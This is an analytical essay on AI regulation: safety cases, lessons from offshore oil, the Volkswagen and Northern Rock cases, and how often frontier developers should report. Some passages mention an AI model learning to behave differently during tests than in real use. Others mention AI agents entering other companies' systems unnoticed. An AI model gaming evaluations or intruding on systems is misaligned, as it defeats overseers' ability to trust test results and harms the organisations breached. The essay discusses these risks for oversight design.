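If nobody can prove that a model is safe or that it is dangerous, the effect of a rule depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. Coglianese lists this burden among the features that distinguish one performance rule from another. No honest developer could pass if the law made developers demonstrate a risk below 1 in 1,000, and hardly any would fail if the regulator had to demonstrate a higher risk. OpenAI took a cautious approach in August 2026 when it strengthened its protections for Astra because it could not rule out the Critical level of hacking ability, whereas a less cautious company could have waited for proof that the model had reached that level.

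Safety cases put the burden on the developer but let it argue from several kinds of evidence instead of one number. The developer states a claim about a particular use of its model, breaks the claim into parts and gives evidence for each. AISI published a template in 2024 for the simplest kind, an "inability" argument, which tries to show that a model lacks the skill to do serious harm. After Zero Energy, OpenAI could hardly make that argument about its latest models' hacking. It would have to claim something more complicated:

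- The safeguards stop customers from getting help with attacks on power companies.
- Nobody can steal the model's weights and remove the safeguards.
- The model will not attack a power company on its own initiative.
- The company would notice misuse in time to stop it.

An assessor could find the weakest claim and demand better evidence for it, which is an improvement on a single score. But if the assessor were 95% sure of each claim, and the possible errors were independent, they could be only about 81% sure of all four (0.95⁴). A developer can make a reasonable case for release on that basis, but it would not show that the risk is below 1 in 1,000.

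Britain made safety cases compulsory for its offshore oil industry after the Piper Alpha disaster. On 6 July 1988, workers on the North Sea platform started a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Fuel leaked and exploded, and 167 people died. Lord Cullen's public inquiry (1990) criticised the government's inspections as superficial. An inspector had visited the platform the month before the explosion and had not noticed how badly the crews were handing over unfinished work.

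Under regulations from 1992, an operator has to identify the hazards that could cause a major accident, show that it has reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and get the regulator's acceptance before it operates. Under official guidance, the refuge where the crew shelters should have no more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of failing in an accident. Engineers calculated this chance from how often pipes leak, how often leaks ignite and how long walls withstand fire, because nobody could verify it by counting failed refuges. Cullen also wanted a national database of leaks, and the regulator built one from operators' compulsory incident reports, which supplied some of the numbers needed to apply the rule about results.

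British waters have had no platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since. That is encouraging, but other safety measures, such as emergency valves on pipelines, came in at about the same time. Also, if there were about 250 installations throughout, 33 years without such a disaster would show only that the yearly risk for each was below about 1 in 2,750.

Safety cases can become paperwork as well. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Its safety case had not identified the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who wrote it had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for some 30 years, and had treated the safety case as a form to fill in.

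For frontier AI, an assessor would need to know enough to reject a bad argument. Offshore engineers also had decades of data about valves and fires, and did not have to worry that their equipment might behave differently during an inspection. Safety cases therefore look promising mainly as a way to organise evidence and expose gaps, but they cannot make up for missing evidence.

### Leaky buildings, diesel cars and banks

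New Zealand's building rules show the risk of relying on results that take years to appear. Its Building Act of 1991 replaced detailed requirements with a performance-based code. Builders could choose their own designs and materials as long as the building met certain requirements, such as keeping out water that could damage it. Private certifiers competed with local councils to approve the work.

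Many builders put up houses with little or no roof overhang and with cladding that trapped water behind it, often over untreated timber, and the frames rotted. The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* puts the number of leaky and mouldy buildings at up to nearly 90,000, which is the top of the range. In a 2009 study for the government, the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers considered about 42,000 homes more likely, at a cost of around NZ$11 billion.

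The rule had the right goal, but an official could not tell on the day of approval whether a wall would leak in five years. Builders saved money immediately, and by the time owners found the rot, some of the companies had gone out of business. The private certifiers got into trouble when insurers stopped covering them, and licensed verifiers who approve AI models could face the same problem. The government eventually ended the certifiers' role, brought back treated timber and issued much more detailed guidance on cladding. All this happened even though building is a mature trade with centuries of experience in keeping out rain.

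In Volkswagen's case, by contrast, the regulator could measure exhaust emissions quite accurately. But the company had programmed its diesel cars to detect the laboratory test, and on the road they emitted more than 40 times the legal limit. Regulators missed this for nearly seven years, according to Coglianese and Nash's *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*. American regulators should not have been surprised, because makers of truck engines had used a similar trick in the 1990s, releasing more than a million excess tons of nitrogen oxides and possibly contributing to over 4,100 early deaths.

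Regulators discovered Volkswagen's cheating only because a small non-profit paid a university researcher to test two of the company's cars on the road. The equivalent for AI would be to compare a model's test results with records of what it does for real customers, which few outsiders could arrange as easily as a road test.

Volkswagen broke an explicit ban on devices that defeat the test, and it faced a $14.7 billion judgment. The Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, suggests in its guidance on writing performance standards that agencies consider large penalties where cheating is likely. Large penalties make sense when a company's engineers write the cheat, but an AI model might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone at the company intending it or knowing. A fine would still give the developer a reason to look for the problem if the developer had some way to find it.

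British bank supervision before 2008 shows what can go wrong when the required result is stated as a broad principle. The Financial Services Authority (FSA) relied heavily on eleven principles, one of which required every firm to "maintain adequate financial resources". Northern Rock, a fast-growing mortgage lender, appeared to comply. It had enough capital by the official measure, and few of its borrowers were behind on their payments. In June 2007 the FSA approved a new way of calculating Northern Rock's capital, which let the lender plan a higher dividend.

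Northern Rock's weakness was its heavy dependence on borrowing from financial markets. When those markets froze in August 2007, it could not replace the money. Customers queued to withdraw their savings in September, and the government nationalised the bank the following February. The Financial Services Authority (FSA) had scheduled its full reviews of Northern Rock three years apart. In March 2009 the FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, said that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles".

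His remark puts too much blame on the bankers' characters. The principle covered the danger, and an attentive supervisor could have used it to challenge Northern Rock's borrowing long before the run. Banks also failed in the United States, which had more detailed rules, so Britain's broad wording cannot be the whole explanation. The FSA kept its principles after the crisis but hired more supervisors and had them question banks' business plans more aggressively. A regulator that enforced a broad duty to keep AI risk acceptable would need similar staff from the start, and could not leave three years between reviews when a hacking test can go out of date in eight months.

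## How often developers should report

A reporting law must set both what reports contain and when they are due, and people who agree on the contents can disagree on the timing. Reason Foundation supports SB 53 as a whole but dislikes its quarterly summaries of internal risk. Someone could reasonably want a full account of every new model and every accident, yet see no point in a report that is due even when nothing has happened.

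### Dates, releases and events

A law can make a report due on a fixed date, when a developer releases a model, or when a listed event happens. Here is when officials would learn of the same developments if the law used only one of these triggers:

| What happens | Fixed date, every six months | Each release | Listed events |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company releases a much stronger model | Up to six months later | At once | At once, if the law lists it |
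| A much stronger model works only inside the company | Up to six months later | Not until release, if ever | When the company decides that it counts |
| Twenty small updates add up to a large change | Up to six months later | Perhaps never, since each is minor | Perhaps never, for the same reason |
| The company cuts back its security team | Up to six months later | At the next release, if the form covers it | Only if the law lists it |
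| Agents break into another company and nobody notices | Not until somebody notices | Not until somebody notices | Not until somebody notices |

Release triggers miss models that a company uses but does not sell, and some of the most important changes now involve those models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up AI research inside the company. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own work probably explained most of the increase. Such an acceleration is not tied to a release, so a release trigger can miss it. The public learned of this one because Anthropic gave METR access, and even then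 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster.

Reporting only on fixed dates can delay news of sudden changes. If OpenAI's only duty had been to report at the end of June and December, it could have withheld its August 2026 warning about Astra's hacking ability for another four months. A company could also plan around a fixed date by starting to use a risky model internally just after the period that a report covers.

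Event triggers depend on the company noticing the event and then classifying it correctly. Anthropic took months to notice that its models had entered three organisations' systems. Classification can be just as difficult. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary safety framework, sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The company meets it if AI capabilities are advancing at double the earlier rate, or it expects them to, and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. In early November Anthropic wrote in its share offering document that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks the company has already crossed it. She works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, and had not seen the unredacted assessment.

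The estimate runs from 1.3 to 3 times, so neither reading is clearly wrong. But the company makes the decision, and it has a stake in the outcome because, under the policy, a model that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable", and a heavily redacted risk report on such a model must go to an outside reviewer.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make a better case for fixed reporting dates than routine for its own sake. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, they argue that the law should place duties on large developers, not on particular models or uses of AI.

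They first object that training computation has become a poor sign of what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which did better at mathematics and coding because it spent longer reasoning about each question. The much smaller o1-mini also beat many leading models in those subjects, yet it would almost certainly have fallen below SB 1047's threshold. Training computation is also hard to count, because legislators would have to decide whether to include failed training runs, generating artificial training data, and any learning a model does after release.

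It is also hard to say when a model is new. Developers fine-tune existing models, combine them and connect them to other software. Requiring a full report after every minor adjustment would be excessive, but a rule that ignores small changes could miss an important one. Suppose a developer updates a model twenty times and each update improves its score on some measure by 5%. No single update looks like a new model, but together they raise the score to about 2.7 times its original value (1.05²⁰).

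Some risks don't come from any single model. A developer might protect a valuable training method poorly, or quietly abolish an internal safety committee. It might have a highly capable agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model with a good deal of it, which could be more dangerous together than either is alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare developers to banks, where a failure in the company's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. By contrast, a medicine that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its manufacturer does later.

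They therefore suggest covering any company that spends more than, for example, $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. Such a company might have to disclose at regular intervals whether it has found major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it is training, storing or deploying, and how it looked for them. Between those dates, it would disclose any major decision likely to substantially increase capability or the risk of severe harm, whatever it called the decision. They offer this as an illustration and do not say how long the interval should be.

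The duty to disclose major decisions brings back some of the vagueness they want to avoid, because "substantial" is no easier to define than "new". They accept that new abilities would still be difficult to detect and measure. But misclassifying a change would matter less under their scheme, since the next regular report would have to cover it. If the law required reports only when a model was released, the company might never have to mention the change.

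Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that if a law applies only once a developer finds something dangerous, developers have a reason not to look. They are discussing which companies a law should cover, but requiring reports only after certain events creates the same incentive. Regular reports weaken that incentive if they must describe the tests the company ran, because a developer that had not looked would have to say so.

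The two writers' spending threshold, like California's computing threshold, could miss dangerous models that are cheap to build, and they say they have no very good answer to this. They worry less that a large developer would split itself into small companies to escape the law, because courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat connected companies as one.

### The intervals in law and in the proposals

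The main schedules differ in what they cover as well as in how often reports are due:

| | Regular report | Between regular reports |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Summary of internal-use risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies | Report on each release; incidents within 15 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Updates on the most capable models every six months | Incidents within 2 to 15 days |
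| Anthropic's own policy | Company-wide risk report every three to six months | Analysis of a much riskier internal model within 30 days of identifying it |
| Anthropic's proposal for law | Company-wide risk report every six months "to start" | System card on release; incidents within 15 days |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Confidential filing on automated AI research every quarter | Material change in that automation within four business days |

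The four-day deadline applies only to changes in how far AI is automating a developer's research, so a sudden improvement in AI's hacking ability would not trigger it unless it came with such a change. Americans for Responsible Innovation singles out automated research partly because humans will probably oversee less of the work as AI does more of it. The group borrowed the design from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which requires American public companies to file quarterly reports and to disclose certain major events within four business days.

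The deadlines for reports due between the regular ones also start at different points. The 30 days in Anthropic's policy run from the date the company determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. A company that took two months to reach that conclusion could publish about three months after the first warning signs and still comply with the policy.

Anthropic (2026) recounts that an early version of its policy called for evaluations every three months, and that one round finished three days late because staff were improving their methods. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". This is a serious argument against very frequent reports, because hurried tests could produce a report that is on time but falsely reassuring. However, it is only one company's account of a deadline it missed, and the company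 has since moved partway back toward the shorter interval. Its risk reports are now due every three to six months, although a report can draw on tests the company has already run.

Regular and event-triggered reports work better together than either does alone. Suppose a developer correctly classifies 70% of important changes and reports them within a week. With event triggers alone, officials would never hear about the other 30%, while with six-monthly reports alone they would hear about everything, but three months late on average. With both, the average delay would be about one month (0.7 × one week + 0.3 × three months). This assumes that the regular report includes the changes the company misclassified, though it would still miss any the company never noticed.

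### How much can change between reports

If a measure of AI ability doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(r/d) over a reporting interval of *r* months. The best-known measure is METR's "time horizon", which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, with length measured by how long the task takes a human.

The estimated doubling time has fallen. METR (2026) gives about seven months for its original data, from 2019 to 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months for the chart METR updated in November, and reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially. The AI Security Institute's February estimate for hacking tasks was 4.7 months.

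| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | In 6 months | In 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |
| 4.7 months | 1.6 times | 2.4 times | 5.9 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 2 months (hypothetical) | 2.8 times | 8 times | 64 times |

The last row shows what would happen if a four-month doubling time fell to two months. METR's assessment of Anthropic makes this case worth considering, but the assessment used a different measure and covered one company, so the row is not a forecast.

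Reports are also slightly out of date when they appear. Anthropic's policy lets a risk report describe the situation as it was up to 30 days before publication. If reports came out every six months, the latest one could therefore describe models from seven months earlier by the time the next was due. With a four-month doubling time, the measure would by then be 3.4 times as high. If reports came out every three months, it would have doubled.

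A legislator could instead choose how much growth to tolerate between reports and calculate the interval from that. To keep growth to a factor of *k*, a legislator should set the interval at *d* × log₂*k* months, where *d* is the doubling time in months. If the limit is a doubling, the interval should equal the doubling time, currently about four months. If progress sped up, the interval would have to shrink. Anthropic's proposal allows for more frequent reports in that case, but somebody would need the power to order them.

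This arithmetic depends on a measure that has several problems. The measure works best on tasks that a computer can check. According to Newsroom America, models in METR's update also tried to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. They tested public models, so their results may lag behind the models companies use internally.

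The estimates are also imprecise. In January 2026 the upper end of METR's range for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times its central estimate, which is more than the measure grows in three months. METR had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Some of the errors affect every model in the same way, so a comparison of two models is more reliable than either estimate alone. But anyone who relied only on this measure in a quarterly report could easily mistake noise for progress.

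In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) objects that the charts overstate what AI does in real work. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, task lengths extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's. That gap alone would not affect the choice of interval, because the formula depends on the growth rate, not the starting level. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. If that continued and other companies were similar, a six-month interval would be easier to defend. The evidence from Anthropic suggests the opposite, but the company has published too little for outsiders to settle the question.

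Danger can also grow faster or slower than ability. A model might triple its time horizon and still be unable to attack a power company, or a modest improvement might take it past the last obstacle, as seems to have happened between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the Zero Energy network. The arithmetic is therefore a strong reason to reject yearly reports, but it isn't enough to choose between reporting every three months and every six.

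### What quarterly accounts can teach

Economists have studied the effects of reporting frequency mainly through company accounts. Critics say quarterly accounts make managers chase short-term profits, while supporters say investors need the information.

American companies moved from yearly to half-yearly and then quarterly accounts at different times between 1950 and 1970, so Arthur Kraft, Rahul Vashishtha and Mohan Venkatachalam (2018) could compare those that had switched with those that had not. Companies that began reporting more often cut their investment substantially, and the researchers thought the most likely reason was short-term thinking. But Renhui Fu, Kraft and Huai Zhang (2012), who studied nearly the same period, found that more frequent reports narrowed the gap between what insiders and investors knew, and made it cheaper for companies to raise money from shareholders.

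Britain began requiring quarterly statements from listed companies in 2007 and dropped the requirement in 2014. Robert Pozen, Suresh Nallareddy and Shivaram Rajgopal (2017) found that neither change had a material effect on investment. The British statements could be short descriptions without full accounts, which may be why they did less harm than the American reports. Fewer than 10% of the companies had stopped issuing quarterly reports by the end of 2015. Those that stopped tended to lose analyst coverage, but they had chosen to stop and may have differed from the rest in other ways.

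In the United States, the SEC proposed on 5 May 2026 to let public companies file half-yearly reports instead of quarterly ones (Newsfile, *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies*, 2026). Companies choosing this option would have 40 or 45 days after the end of the half-year to file (PLI, *SEC Proposes Rules to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting*). The SEC expects managers to spend less time on interim reports and more on strategy and new products (Mondaq, *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting Regime for Public Companies*). It also hopes to persuade more companies to go public, an aim that Sadovi (2026) connects to its "Make IPOs Great Again" campaign in *SEC's semiannual reporting proposal draws groundswell of opposition*.

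Investors' organisations have objected to the proposal. The CFA Institute and two bodies representing financial advisers expect it to widen information gaps and raise costs, according to Almazora's *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (2026). The campaign group Keep It Quarterly counts more than 200,000 public comments, 99% of them opposed, in *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026). Those figures measure opinion among people who chose to comment and are weak evidence of the proposal's likely effects. The SEC had apparently not adopted the rule by early December.

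Persson (2026), in *The SEC tried semiannual reporting before; here's why it went back*, warns that giving companies more options may make the market less standardised. The same objection applies to California's SB 53, which lets each developer propose its own schedule. If one developer's summary described its models in January and another's described them in June, the second developer would have had five more months to improve its models. With a four-month doubling time, that alone could make the second developer's models look 2.4 times as capable.

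The rest of the comparison with quarterly accounts is weaker. Those accounts can discourage investment because managers want to meet profit forecasts and share prices fall when they miss. Safety reports have no such target unless a regulator creates one by punishing bad results. Frequent safety reports are more likely to cause the problem Anthropic described, where specialists who are already busy rush their tests.

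A company's finances change much more slowly than AI abilities. If its revenue grows by 20% a year, it grows by about 5% in a quarter, while METR's measure of AI ability grows by about 70%. Accounting has standard units and auditors, so two quarterly reports are easy to compare, which is not yet true of two risk reports. An American company that moved to half-yearly accounts would still have to disclose major events within days, but no American law requires a developer to disclose a major jump in the ability of a model it uses only internally.

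Securities law has already filled a little of that gap by accident. Anthropic's statement that it might soon meet its own threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared in a document for investors, not in a filing under SB 53. Now that its shares trade publicly, the company has to update its risk disclosures every quarter if the risks have changed materially. If the SEC adopts its proposal, Anthropic could presumably choose to update them every six months instead.
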